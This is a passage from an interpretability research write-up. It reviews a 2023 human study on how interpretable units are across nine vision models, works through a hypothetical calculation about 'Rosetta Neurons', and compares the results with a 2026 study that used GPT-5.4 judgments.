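In an earlier study, *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) tested how well people could understand individual units in nine vision models and found no benefit from scale. The models had 6.8 to 89 million parameters, and their training sets ranged from about 1 million to 400 million images.

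The researchers picked 84 units at random from each model. For each unit, participants saw nine images that activated it strongly and nine that activated it weakly, then chose which of two new images would activate it more. More than 1,900 people took part, and 30 people saw each unit.

Participants were right about 80% of the time for all nine models, where guessing would give 50%. Neither larger models nor more training data made the units easier to understand. None of the models scored higher than GoogLeNet, the smallest and oldest, and some of the newest scored slightly lower. The 80% overstates how well people understood the units, because the two new images were the most and least activating ones in the dataset. When the researchers used slightly less extreme images for two of the models, accuracy dropped sharply.

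These results are compatible with Rosetta Neurons becoming more selective as models grow, because a random sample consists mostly of other neurons. Suppose that 10% of the neurons in a small model are Rosetta Neurons, and that 60% of these have a single clear meaning, compared with 30% of the rest. Overall, 33% of neurons have a clear meaning. Suppose also that in a model with ten times as many neurons, only 4% are Rosetta Neurons, but 80% of these have a clear meaning. If the rest stay at 30%, the overall share falls to 32%. A random sample of 84 neurons from the larger model would include only three or four Rosetta Neurons, too few to reveal the improvement.

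The largest model that Zimmermann and colleagues tested was about as big as the smallest vision models in the 2026 study. Their models differed in design as well as size, and many of their units came from convolution and normalisation layers rather than MLPs. The 2023 results can't rule out that random neurons become clearer in much larger models. But the GPT-5.4 judgments suggest that they don't, because the share of non-Rosetta neurons with a single clear feature fell as models grew, and these neurons make up a growing majority.
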